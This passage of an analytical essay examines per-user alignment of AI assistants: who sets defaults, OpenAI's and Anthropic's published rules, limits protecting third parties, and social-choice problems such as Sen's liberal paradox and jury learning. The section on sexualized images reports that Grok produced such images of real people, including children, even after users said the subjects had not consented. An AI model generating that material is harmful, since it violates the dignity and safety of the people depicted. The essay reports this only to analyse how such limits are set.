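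"Assume an objective point of view" is a user-level default in OpenAI's Model Spec. It predates the October 2025 version, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarize the two updates since then without mentioning a change to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone can adapt to the user but truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes".

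The assistant can learn from a user's history that she likes short replies, but it shouldn't infer her political stance from the same history. This rule is a sensible protection against stereotyping, but it also means the assistant isn't supposed to personalize its answers to contested questions on which people in different social positions disagree. Everyone gets the same answer to those questions unless they ask for another.

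That shared answer depends on the type of question. For factual questions, OpenAI wants the model to rely on evidence. For moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it wants the model to describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but to say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Where there are several significant views, the model should give each one attention according to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

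Evidence is a good basis for dividing attention between views. Acceptance is harder to defend, because OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. The eight housekeepers have just worked out that their quota may be injuring them, and almost nobody else has heard this view. The manager's view, that a quota is an ordinary way to plan a shift, is probably much more common. The hotel's injury records might provide enough evidence to make up for this, but the housekeepers don't have them. Until they do, an assistant that divides its attention by acceptance will mostly explain the manager's view.

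OpenAI comes close to making this point when it tells its models not to avoid polarizing topics, on the grounds that a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Giving a new view very little space has a similar but weaker effect.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard the line is to draw. A user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI wants the model to reply "Absolutely!" and treats it as a violation to bring up the nation's unfinished work for marginalized communities. The preferred reply is better in one way, since a person who asks for reassurance hasn't asked for a lecture. But the holiday has always been painful for some Americans, and they might find the other reply more honest. OpenAI had to decide which of these people the model should answer by default, and it published its decision and its reasons. Choosing a standpoint has therefore become part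 of setting the default. The word "objective" partly hides that choice again, because a user who reads it may not suspect that anyone made one.

### When someone else sets the default

The housekeeper may not be the only person who can change how her assistant behaves. If the hotel builds its own assistant on OpenAI's models, the hotel is the developer, and its instructions outrank hers. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and when a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model firmly says no. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the developer has changed the default. It generally allows this anyway, though some forms of deception break its rules. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI promises to keep outside developers from introducing biases that would stop users from forming informed opinions.

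The hotel would only need to instruct the assistant once to treat room quotas as settled company policy. The housekeeper could still ask her assistant to question the quota, but it would be supposed to follow the hotel's instruction.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 sets out a similar arrangement. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, businesses that build on Claude can adjust its behaviour within them, and users can make further adjustments that the business allows, such as asking for blunter feedback or cruder language. On contested political questions, Claude should by default offer balanced information in neutral terms and not volunteer its own opinions. Anthropic compares this to the reticence of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. The comparison is apt, but people also disagree about whether judges and civil servants are neutral, often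 according to who has benefited from their decisions.

Both companies give businesses more say than users, understandably, because a bank needs to know that its assistant will stick to banking. But this limits per-user alignment, since a user can sometimes change a default only if her employer agrees.

### Defaults that change underneath users

A default can also change while the user does nothing. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose a preset personality, such as Professional, Candid or Quirky. Tech Digest's *OpenAI introduces user controls for ChatGPT tone and enthusiasm* reports that they can also set warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use to "More", "Less" or "Default". In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational. In May, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that a new default model would use fewer gratuitous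 emoji and draw more on past chats, uploaded files and connected Gmail accounts. Paying subscribers got the extra personalization first, so free users stayed closer to the shared default for longer.

Aligning the assistant to each user has removed the need to choose a standpoint on emoji and other matters of style. But "More" and "Less" presumably mean more or less than a default that OpenAI can change. A user who chose "Less" warmth in December might have found her assistant friendlier in February without changing her settings.

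The memory changes matter more. ChatGPT's memory, introduced in 2024, at first depended on strong cues, such as a user telling it to remember a trip. OpenAI says a background process now goes through past conversations and writes memories without a request from the user, and that ChatGPT keeps the details "it determines are most important". Users can read a summary, correct it, return to the older system or switch memory off.

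The new system could help the housekeeper by connecting the passing remarks she has made about her sore back for two years, which she never asked the assistant to remember. But somebody at OpenAI had to train it to judge what is important. It may save the back pain as a health matter and forget the remark about Sunday departures, or save both and never link them. She can correct a wrong memory, but she would have trouble noticing that one was missing.

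### Where the middle is

Some of OpenAI's statements suggest that a company can simply set political defaults in the middle and let users adjust them. In *The power of personalized AI* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted its models to be "as politically unbiased as possible by default", while one user's customized ChatGPT might answer very differently from another's. In August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT should have a "middle stance" that users could push a long way in either direction. He also said future versions would comply with an executive order on ideological neutrality that President Trump had signed the month before.

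The order applies to language models that US federal agencies buy. It tells developers not to deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This fits Altman's plan well, since both start from a neutral default that the user can change.

Choosing the middle is difficult because there are many middle positions. In an invented example, pollsters in two countries ask how far the law should limit workloads such as room quotas, from 1 (leave it to employers) to 5 (strict legal limits).

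| Country | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 2 |
| B | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 35% | 4 |

An assistant that took the median view in each country would lean towards employers in country A and towards legal limits in country B. If the developer instead chose 3 for both, the middle of the scale, 55% of people in A would want less regulation than the default, and 65% of people in B would want more.

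The developer could also pool its users' views and set the default at the median. With three users in A for every one in B, the median is 3. If the developer then gains users in B until the proportions are reversed, the median rises to 4, even though nobody has changed their mind about room quotas.

The range of views included also matters. If the pollsters in country B leave out everyone who gave answer 5 because they consider it too extreme, the median there drops from 4 to 3. The scale also can't represent the housekeepers' own suggestion that a departing guest's room should count double, because they were arguing about how to measure their work and the scale only runs from less law to more law.

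Someone first has to decide whether a question is contested. OpenAI has its models present two sides on higher taxes for the wealthy but give a plain answer on slavery. Both decisions look right today. But in the United States in 1850, an assistant that looked for the middle of accepted opinion would have found a middle position on slavery too, and accepted opinion would have largely excluded the views of enslaved people.

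The executive order also defines what counts as ideology in AI systems, and the concepts it objects to include systemic racism, unconscious bias and intersectionality. Supporters of the order would say that a model's output is partisan if it presents these concepts as fact when the user hasn't asked about them, and sometimes they would be right. But systemic racism is also an explanation of how some social arrangements work, and people can test it against evidence in one area at a time, such as housing or policing. A default that treats the whole concept as ideology will fit the understanding of people who have never needed the concept better than that of people who arrived at it by comparing their experiences.

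The median is still a reasonable default, because no other point on the scale is closer to people's answers on average. In country A, the average distance is 1.1 points from a default of 2 and 2.5 points from a default of 5. But the median is a fair compromise only for a particular population, on a particular scale, about a question that somebody has classed as open. If a company publishes how it chose the population, the scale and the open questions, others can dispute its choice of standpoint. Just calling the result neutral evades that choice.

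### Ways to choose a default

Most companies set defaults using their own judgment. OpenAI says that any employee can propose changes to its Model Spec, that dozens have written parts of it, and that people from several departments approve the final text. This approach is quick and produces consistent rules, and people know whom to complain to. OpenAI was pleasantly surprised by how often its staff reached real consensus once they wrote down the trade-offs precisely. That may be because precise writing clears up confusion, or because people at the same AI company tend to agree.

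A company has chosen a default badly when people in one social position keep overriding it and everyone else leaves it alone. Another bad sign is a default that keeps changing to suit whoever complained last. Tech Digest reports that OpenAI withdrew an update in 2025 after users found ChatGPT too flattering, then made GPT-5 warmer after users found it too cold. Both corrections may have been right, but people who complain online aren't a random sample of users.

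A company can also ask the public. In 2025, OpenAI ran a "collective alignment" survey of just over 1,000 people around the world. They ranked several replies to prompts on which people's values differ and explained their rankings. OpenAI then compared their preferences with what the Model Spec implied and decided which disagreements to act on. OpenAI credits this process with several improvements in the Spec's September 2025 update.

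Surveying 1,000 people about the defaults gives outsiders some influence, and their explanations can reveal problems that employees missed. But a sample of that size reveals little about small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members in a representative sample. If five of the ten preferred a reply, the margin of error would be about 31 percentage points either way, so the survey could hardly distinguish a split group from one that mostly agrees. The respondents also answer alone, so they can't compare experiences. One test of the result is to reweight the answers, for example by counting each country equally instead of each person. If a different default wins, the result depended on the weighting. A survey has also failed if the company adopts only the changes it already wanted.

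Alternatively, the developer can set no default and require each user to choose before her first conversation. The case for this is strong when a wrong guess would be serious and the options are easy to understand, as with whether the assistant may use health records. It works less well for political or moral stances, because a new user doesn't yet know how the options differ in practice and won't answer forty questions about topics that may never come up. Someone also has to write the options. The developer can check whether the approach is failing by shuffling their order. If many users pick whichever option comes first, that option is in effect a default.

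The least familiar method is to vary the default by starting each new user at random with one of several reasonable versions. This avoids giving everyone the same stance and shows the developer how much the default affects which version people use. Suppose one version of the housekeeper's assistant takes workplace rules for granted and another also mentions that staff can question them. After three months, to use figures that are also invented, 80% of the users who started with the first version are still using it, and 30% of those who started with the second have switched to the first. Starting with the first version rather than the second therefore raised the share of users on the first by 50 percentage points, which means that whoever set the default determined the version for about half of the users.

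Assigning versions at random doesn't work for factual questions, because some of the versions would be wrong. It also treats people arbitrarily, since two housekeepers with the same question could get different advice by chance and never find out why. The method has failed if users who start with a version that suits them badly do worse and still don't switch. The developer also still chooses which versions are reasonable enough to include.

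A developer could combine these methods by using its own judgment for facts, requiring users to make a choice about sensitive data, and surveying people about the wording of contested answers. Whichever method it prefers, a short randomized trial on a small share of users would be worth running to see how many switch from the default to the version that suits them. The choice of default matters little if almost everyone switches within a week, but it matters as much as a rule if almost nobody does.

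### If users can change it, does it matter?

Altman's plan assumes that a default imposes nothing on people if they can easily change it. This idea has considerable merit, because somebody has to set a starting point, and a company that lets users change it with one sentence is far less domineering than one that doesn't. OpenAI also tells its models to argue for almost any opinion when a user asks, so a housekeeper who already thinks her quota is unfair can get help saying so.

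The argument works for people who know what they would change. Before the conversation at the bus stop, the housekeeper didn't know there was anything to change. Nothing in the pacing tips she received suggested that the assistant had taken the quota as given, or that it would have mentioned her colleagues under a different default. She was free to ask for one, but nothing had prompted her to.

What the default is called matters too, because people tend to follow a default more when they take it as a recommendation. One that its maker calls objective should be particularly hard to leave. To get a different answer, the housekeeper has to ask for something other than objectivity. Many people would hesitate to do that, especially if they partly suspect that the problem is their own age or slowness.

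A default that is easy to change can still have a large total effect. If a million people ask about their workload and 90% keep the default, 900,000 get advice from the same starting point. Although each of them could have changed it, the combined effect is that tired employees are more likely to try to work faster and less likely to talk to each other.

A developer can bring the objection closer to the truth by showing the default in the answers it affects, instead of in a settings menu. Axios describes a small step toward this, a control that shows ChatGPT users some of the memories and past chats behind an answer. Developers could do the same for assumptions. After its tips on pacing, the housekeeper's assistant could add, "I've assumed that the quota can't change. Should I look at that too?"

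## Setting limits to protect people other than the user

The hotel housekeeper can ask her own assistant to question the room quota, but she has no say over her manager's assistant, which drafts the roster that determines how many rooms she cleans on Sunday. Defenders of per-user alignment deal with such effects through limits, which are rules on a system's behaviour that no user can change. The system's behaviour could vary between users where it mainly affects the user, but would be the same for everyone where it affects other people.

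### Internal and external effects

Gârbacea calls these internal and external effects. Besides harm to third parties, she counts factual accuracy and safety-critical information as external. She also has a middle category for value-laden topics, emotionally charged conversations and vulnerable users. She would let developers personalize in these cases as long as users can see and correct what the system has learned about them and safeguards keep it from reinforcing harmful patterns.

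Somebody also has to write the rules. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, proposed a framework with three tiers.

| Tier | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One: immutable restrictions | Lawmakers, with the model's provider implementing the rule | No terrorist content or threats of violence |
| Two: optional restrictions and requirements | The model's provider, or a business that builds on the model | Follow the company's style guide |
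| Three: tailored requirements | The user | Be sarcastic |

A lower tier cannot override a higher one. If the provider blocks bomb-making advice at tier one, neither a business nor a user can restore it.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies the economic concept of an externality, such as pollution from a factory, to AI. An AI system creates an externality when it affects people without their agreement and the beneficiary doesn't compensate them. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues the goals of whoever operates it, regardless of externalities. It has *social alignment* if it pursues the goals of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The paper gives the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, finds out that it is making politics more polarized, and leaves it running. The system does what Mark wants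 but harms other people. Per-user alignment is a form of direct alignment, with each user in Mark's place.

Korinek and Balwit complain that researchers often write about aligning AI with "our" goals without saying whose those are. One definition they quote comes from *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, though Russell takes up the question later in the book. He imagines a robot loyal only to its owner, Harriet. She has forgotten her anniversary dinner and arranged to meet an important official that evening, so the robot delays the official's plane. Making owners legally liable for damage would help, but a clever machine could look for harms that are legal or hard to trace. Russell also imagines a robot that gives everyone's interests equal weight. Few people would buy it, because when Harriet comes home hungry, it leaves to help people abroad who need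 it more.

A developer could in principle choose a point between the two robots by scoring actions as the benefit to the user plus λ times the effect on everyone else. With λ at 0, the assistant serves only its user, and with λ at 1, a stranger's interests count as much as the user's. A limit is cruder because it leaves λ at 0 up to some threshold and forbids everything beyond it. Limits are much easier to write and check than a weighted sum, but someone still has to decide where to set them.

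### Sexualized images of real people

Around the beginning of January 2026, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was making sexualized images of real people, including children, at users' request. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok still made such images when users told it outright that the people in them had not consented. In those cases, Grok already had the most important fact about the third party.

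X put the responsibility on its users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement in which X threatened consequences for "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content". Punishing users might deter some of them, but it happens only after the image has been made, whereas a limit on Grok would have stopped Grok from making it.

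Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January. In October, it announced that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had met its legal duties, which include assessing the risk of illegal content and making such content easy to report. It had not yet reached even a provisional finding against X, which could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The number of images is also uncertain. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) refers to millions but gives no source.

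The European Union banned AI systems built to generate intimate material of people without their consent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent this. The ban applies to realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) confirms that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

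The distinction between internal and external effects works well here. If the person depicted refuses, a user's wish for such an image carries no weight. The rule is the same for every user, but it lets each person decide whether anyone may make such images of them.

Legislators still had to choose a standpoint when they decided which images count as intimate. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* reports researcher Silvia Semenzin's concern that people in different cultures define intimacy differently. A woman who always covers her hair may feel undressed if someone alters a photograph of her to show it, but a court is unlikely to treat hair as an intimate part. Semenzin also thinks that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove its absence.

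The European Commission made part of this choice openly. Its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen called the images "a form of gender-based violence, mainly targeting women and girls". TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* puts the share of deepfake pornography that targets women at 99%, which supports her description. An official who saw each image as one user's prank on one victim might have left the matter to existing harassment laws. The choice of standpoint has moved from the assistant to a legislature, where people can see and debate it.

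### Hostile text about a group

Nobody can refuse consent on behalf of a whole group the way a person in a photograph can refuse it for themselves. Kirk and colleagues suggest that even a personalized model should refuse to write something hateful about gay people, and they worry about users who adapt a model to produce misogynistic comments in bulk. Few people would object to limits in these cases. Many requests are less clear, such as a request for jokes about an immigrant's accent or an essay arguing that a certain religion makes people violent.

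Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, and 70% of its members consider a text about the group harmful, but only 30% of other people do. (These figures are invented, but group differences do tend to be larger when a text is about the group.) Overall, 32% of people consider it harmful, so a rule that follows the overall majority allows the text, while one that follows the group's majority forbids it. Letting each user decide doesn't settle the matter, because the users who want the text are mostly outside the group.

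A group's members bear most of the harm from offensive language about them, which makes letting the group decide look fairer. But some members may not object to such language, including comedians or novelists who want to use it themselves. And if every group could veto texts about it, hotel managers could block an angry leaflet by the housekeepers.

A developer might forbid contempt for any group, which would rule out the leaflet if it called managers parasites. Many rules on hate speech instead protect listed characteristics such as race, religion and sexual orientation, but rarely occupation. Such a rule would allow the leaflet, but also jokes that call cleaners stupid. A rule that considered power could allow the leaflet and forbid the jokes, but to write it the developer would have to decide who has power over whom, which people in different social positions disagree about.

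Whether anyone else reads the text also matters. If a man asks for contemptuous stories about women and reads them alone, any effect on others is indirect. Kirk and colleagues worry that people who keep reading such material become more set in their views, and they cite research on "incel" forums and white power groups. The man presumably has female colleagues who could be affected. If developers count effects this indirect, hardly any request affects only the user. Even tips on pacing affect other people, because a housekeeper who copes with 16 rooms makes 16 look reasonable for everyone. If developers ignore indirect effects, an assistant may feed the man's contempt for as long as he keeps it to himself.

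Kirk and colleagues suggest letting political views vary within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. They acknowledge that this decision is normative and contentious.

Korinek and Balwit would start from what people agree on. The members of a society may agree that A is better than B and C without agreeing on how to rank B and C. They define a system as socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings on which people broadly agree. This definition works for threats of violence, but it doesn't help a developer decide about most of the harder texts. Even broad agreement can be misleading, since 95% of people may agree that a text is harmless while everyone in the 5% group thinks it is harmful.

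### A lawful roster, many times over

The manager's request for a tighter roster contains nothing hateful or illegal, and he could have drawn up the roster himself with a spreadsheet. Gârbacea's categories don't obviously cover the request, and a developer would probably treat the layout as formatting and the quota as the manager's decision.

The roster does have external effects. Korinek and Balwit discuss AI systems that replace workers, which reduces demand for labour and so lowers wages. Economists call such effects *pecuniary externalities* because they work through market prices. Rosters could have similar effects. Suppose a city has 40 hotels, each with 160 rooms to clean every day. At 16 rooms per person, each hotel needs 10 housekeepers a day, so the city needs 400. One manager's assistant finds a way to raise the quota to 20, so his hotel needs only 8. Once the other managers' assistants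 have done the same, the city needs only 320. With 80 people looking for work, the remaining housekeepers are in a weaker position to ask for higher pay or fewer rooms. A housekeeper who can't manage 20 rooms also can't move to a hotel with a lower quota, because none is left.

The political theorist Iris Marion Young called this kind of result structural injustice. She used the term for cases where social processes put a large group of people at risk of domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities. This usually happens because many people pursue their own aims within accepted rules. Her best-known example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because of plans to redevelop the building. She can't find an affordable flat near her job, so she buys a car so she can live further away, and then can't pay the deposit on the flat she finds. She is about to become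 homeless, even though everyone she deals with may treat her decently and legally.

Young therefore separated responsibility from blame. Blame requires a person whose wrongful act caused the harm. There may be no such person in Sandy's case, but everyone who takes part in the process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. Limits on an assistant's answers work more like blame, because applying them means checking each response on its own for something wrong, and all 40 rosters would pass that check.

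Defenders of per-user alignment can reply that labour law should regulate quotas, and that nobody expects a spreadsheet company to do so. This is largely right. A company that refused to draft lawful rosters would be making employment policy for thousands of hotels, and it could easily be wrong about which quotas are harmful. But an assistant, unlike a spreadsheet, also gives advice. By deciding whether the assistant mentions injuries when it proposes a quota, the company influences all 40 managers.

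Social alignment would require the company to count the housekeepers' welfare, and somebody would have to decide how. Suppose the new quota is worth €200 a day to each hotel. The two housekeepers who lose their jobs lose the equivalent of €50 a day each, and the extra strain costs the other eight €10 each. The benefits exceed the costs by €20, so someone who adds up everyone's welfare would approve. If the strain costs €15 instead, the costs exceed the benefits by €20. Korinek and Balwit also describe the Rawlsian approach, which considers only the worst-off person's welfare and would reject the quota in either case. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that comparing AI systems by their impact makes it easier to give them social objectives other than maximizing total welfare. Someone still has to choose the objective and estimate what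 the strain costs, and a person who has never cleaned 20 rooms in a day may estimate too low.

Other remedies do not involve changing the assistant. Korinek and Balwit suggest impact assessments, like the environmental ones that governments require before an airport is built, and taxes on excessive automation to compensate workers who lose their jobs. These suit structural harm better than a rule about content because they deal with total effects. A developer whose limits cover only the harm that one response can do leaves out the harm that the housekeepers are best placed to notice. If it then says that its limits protect third parties, it is evading a choice of standpoint.

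### Sen's liberal paradox

One could also try to avoid choosing for other people by giving everyone a private sphere in which only they decide. The economist Amartya Sen proved that this can conflict with what everyone wants. His example in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes, and two men whom writers on the paradox call Prude and Lewd.

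| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

In Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020), Prude wants to get rid of the book but would rather read it himself than see Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it but would rather see Prude forced to read it.

Suppose each man has the final say over his own reading. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so he doesn't read it. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so he does. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd.

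Giving the book to Prude on the strength of this shared preference would violate his right not to read it. The three principles together produce a cycle, in which Prude reading beats Lewd reading, Lewd reading beats nobody reading, and nobody reading beats Prude reading. Sen's general result is that no rule can do all of the following:

- Work for every possible combination of rankings.
- Never choose an option if everyone prefers a particular alternative (the Pareto principle).
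- Give at least two people the final say over one choice each.

Mishra (2023) points out in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that the proof needs neither transitivity nor the independence condition from Arrow's theorem, so its result is harder to avoid by relaxing conditions.

### The same problem with two assistants

The book can be replaced by a setting that controls whether the hotel's assistants criticize how the hotel organizes work. The manager and the housekeeper each control the setting on their own assistant. The manager would rather not hear criticism, but he cares more about keeping his staff from hearing it. The housekeeper would like her assistant to be critical, but she cares more that the manager's assistant is, because he can change the quota.

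| Manager's assistant | Housekeeper's assistant | His ranking | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Critical | 4th | 1st |
| Critical | Uncritical | 2nd | 2nd |
| Uncritical | Critical | 3rd | 3rd |
| Uncritical | Uncritical | 1st | 4th |

He does better with an uncritical assistant whatever she chooses, and she does better with a critical one whatever he chooses. So he switches criticism off and she switches it on, which gives both of them their third choice among the four possible outcomes. Both would have preferred that he switch it on and she switch it off. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither user can do better by changing only their own setting, so a developer who looked at either of them alone would see a well-aligned assistant.

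Sen's theorem shows that such conflicts are possible but does not show that they are common. For example, nobody at the hotel minds whether a colleague's assistant uses emoji. People care about each other's assistants mainly when the results affect them, and per-user alignment already had problems in those cases.

### Waiving rights and ignoring meddlers

A standard reply, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard developed in the 1970s, is that people can waive their rights. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes even less. Prude would do better to waive his right and read it himself, which removes the cycle.

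The manager and the housekeeper could make a similar deal, in which he accepts a critical assistant and she accepts an uncritical one. But each would gain by secretly changing the setting back, so someone would have to inspect their private settings. He also controls her shifts, so it would be hard to tell whether she had agreed freely. The other housekeepers are not part of the deal, although they might have benefited if her assistant had prompted her to talk to them.

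Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, someone who depends on another person's goodwill isn't free, even if that person never interferes. This describes the housekeeper's position well. However, *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that a version of Sen's paradox arises for this kind of freedom too.

Another reply is to ignore meddlesome preferences, which are preferences about other people's private affairs. If neither Prude's opinion of Lewd's reading nor Lewd's opinion of Prude's counts, then their shared preference doesn't count either. Lewd gets the book and nobody has a legitimate complaint, which seems right for the novel.

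At the hotel, this would mean ignoring the housekeeper's preference about her manager's assistant. But that assistant draws up her roster, so its behavior is her business too. The manager could say the same about the housekeeper's assistant, because it may encourage her to organize the staff against him. To decide which of these preferences to ignore, a developer needs to know what is private to each user, which is the question the distinction between internal and external effects was supposed to answer.

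According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung extended Sen's theorem to people who conceptualize events differently and proved that individual rights can still conflict with unanimous preferences. So a rule that allowed for the two users' different descriptions of the same events, where he sees a staffing plan and she sees an injury, might reduce their conflict but would not necessarily prevent it.

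### What Mishra concludes from the theorem

Mishra uses Sen's theorem to argue that no model trained democratically through RLHF can respect every user's private ethical preferences, such as a student's wish that a classroom chatbot not use language she considers racist. He recommends that developers publish the voting rules behind their models and build a family of models, each suited to particular groups or tasks.

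Publishing the voting rules is a good idea whatever one thinks of the theorem, but the argument for models aligned to groups is weaker. Mishra illustrates the paradox with two people who rank three statements about a political party. Their rankings don't conflict in the way the paradox requires, because both prefer the neutral statement to the accusation of fascism. Using Sen's own rankings would easily fix this. More seriously, Mishra claims that any RLHF model will be misaligned with every user in some way, but the theorem shows only that some combinations of preferences make a conflict unavoidable.

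The theorem also applies within any group of two or more people. Housekeepers who shared a model might disagree on what it should say about unions, and if they had strong views about what their colleagues should hear, the paradox would return. Giving each person her own model doesn't help either, because the manager and the housekeeper already had one each. Sen's theorem implies that anyone who wants to protect private choices may sometimes have to override a preference everyone shares, and it gives no reason to favour groups over individuals.

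### Who sets the limits

Companies can act fastest. CNA reports that by October 2026, Grok's developer had stopped people in Britain from generating pornographic content with its standalone chatbot. But third parties aren't a company's customers, so a company may lose a subscriber by refusing a request and often loses nothing by granting one that harms a stranger. Kirk and colleagues add that a restriction in a widely used model affects every business that builds on it, so a few companies' ideas of harm can become almost everyone's.

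Laws are slower (the EU's ban began to apply about eleven months after the reports about Grok), but elected legislators can use them to bind companies that would rather not comply. However, the content of tier one depends on the country. Where the law forbids "promoting" homosexuality, following it might require an assistant to turn away a gay teenager who asks whether he is normal. Developers can either let each government choose the standpoint by following every national law or choose it themselves by making exceptions.

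Much of the disagreement is also about things that are legal. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't specified which restrictions belong in which tier, beyond what existing law forbids. They compare this with early drafts of Britain's online safety law, which had a separate category for legal but harmful content. The manager's roster would fit that category, if any.

Gârbacea compares the public deliberation she proposes to the way legal systems set rules even though citizens have different values. She doesn't specify who would take part. If a company invites only its users, third parties are excluded. If it picks 100 people at random from the whole population, there is a 37% chance that it picks nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. A company could reserve places for the people a limit is meant to protect, and let them meet on their own first, but it would have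 to decide who those people are.

The proponents don't regard this remaining collective choice as a defect. When critics object that personalization would destroy shared standards, Gârbacea replies that the challenge is to design the right boundaries and that this is no reason to abandon personalization. Her position is reasonable, and more candid than claiming to be neutral, but it weakens her argument against aggregation. If combining people's preferences about tone imposes values on them, so does combining their views about harm, and Arrow's theorem is as much of a problem for a vote on limits as for a vote on tone. Per-user alignment reduces the number of questions people must settle together, but it mostly removes those on which disagreement did little damage.

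People who aren't users also need a way to contest the limits. The controls that Gârbacea describes in most detail, such as correcting one's profile, are for the user. Under the EU's ban, individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times. A woman who finds a sexualized image of herself knows she has something to complain about, but the housekeeper who sees the number 20 next to her name on the staffroom wall may never find out that an assistant suggested it.

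## Making decisions that bind many people at once

The roster at least began with a request from one user. Many AI outputs have no single user to align to, because one result applies to everybody:

- A forum either removes a post or leaves it up. It could hide the post only from members who would object, but that doesn't help the person it insults if everyone else still reads it.
- An employer with one vacancy can't give each applicant a ranking that puts her first.
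- A school needs one phone policy for all its pupils.
- A council could give each councillor a personal summary of a public consultation, but the councillors would then be debating different evidence.
- A team that asks how to divide its work needs one plan.

A developer could perfectly model everyone affected by such a decision and still not know what the system should do, because those people disagree.

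### A jury of individual models

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a way to make these decisions with individual models. An earlier project, WeBuildAI, had let people build models of their own views and given each model one vote. Jury learning lets whoever runs the system choose who votes. The researchers tried it on toxic online comments, in four steps:

1. The system learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like. The data came from 17,280 people, who had rated 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
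2. The operator describes who should fill each seat on a jury, usually of twelve. A seat might call for a conservative, or for a Black woman.
3. The system randomly picks annotators who fit the descriptions, predicts their ratings and averages them. (For yes-or-no questions, it takes a majority vote.)
4. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the study, and takes the median of the juries' verdicts. A comment counts as toxic if that median is at least 1.

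Taking the median jury keeps a few unusual juries, or a few jurors whose views are badly predicted, from deciding the result. The system also shows how many juries reached the opposite verdict and finds the smallest change in jury seats that would reverse the decision.

The individual models predicted people's ratings fairly well, with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier and 0.81 for a version that used only people's groups. The standard classifier was worst at predicting Black annotators' ratings, with an average error of 1.12. Jury learning cut that to 0.65, close to its error for everyone else.

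### What moderators did with the seats

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose a jury for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the juries. The annotators behind the standard classifier were 74% White. Compared with those annotators, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Replacing the standard classifier with these juries changed whether a comment was labelled toxic in 13.6% of cases, on average.

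That figure compares the juries with the standard classifier, not with each other, so some comments may have switched because jury learning predicts people better, not because the juries included different people. The comments that switched were also more divisive. Two annotators disagreed about them 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

Ten of the 16 moderators gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. Six cited marginalization or historical harm as a reason to give a group more or less voice. These principles often favour the same people in cases of online abuse, but they can conflict.

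### Two juries at the hotel

Suppose the hotel has a staff forum, and after the conversation at the bus stop a housekeeper posts that the managers are wrecking people's backs for a bonus. The forum removes personal attacks, which it defines as posts that a jury rates at 1 or more. It has models of twelve staff members, and every model is perfect. Operator A gives out six seats in proportion to the size of each group, and two-thirds of the staff are housekeepers. Operator B gives each group the same number of seats. (All of this is invented.)

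| Staff | Predicted ratings | Average | Seats, jury A | Seats, jury B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeepers | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| Receptionists | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Managers | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The average verdicts are:

- Jury A: (4 × 0.25 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 6 = 0.67, so the post stays up.
- Jury B: (2 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 6 = 1.08, so the post comes down.

Drawing different people for the same jury composition seldom changes the decision. Of the 16 possible juries that fit A's composition, 15 keep the post, while 168 of the 216 that fit B's remove it.

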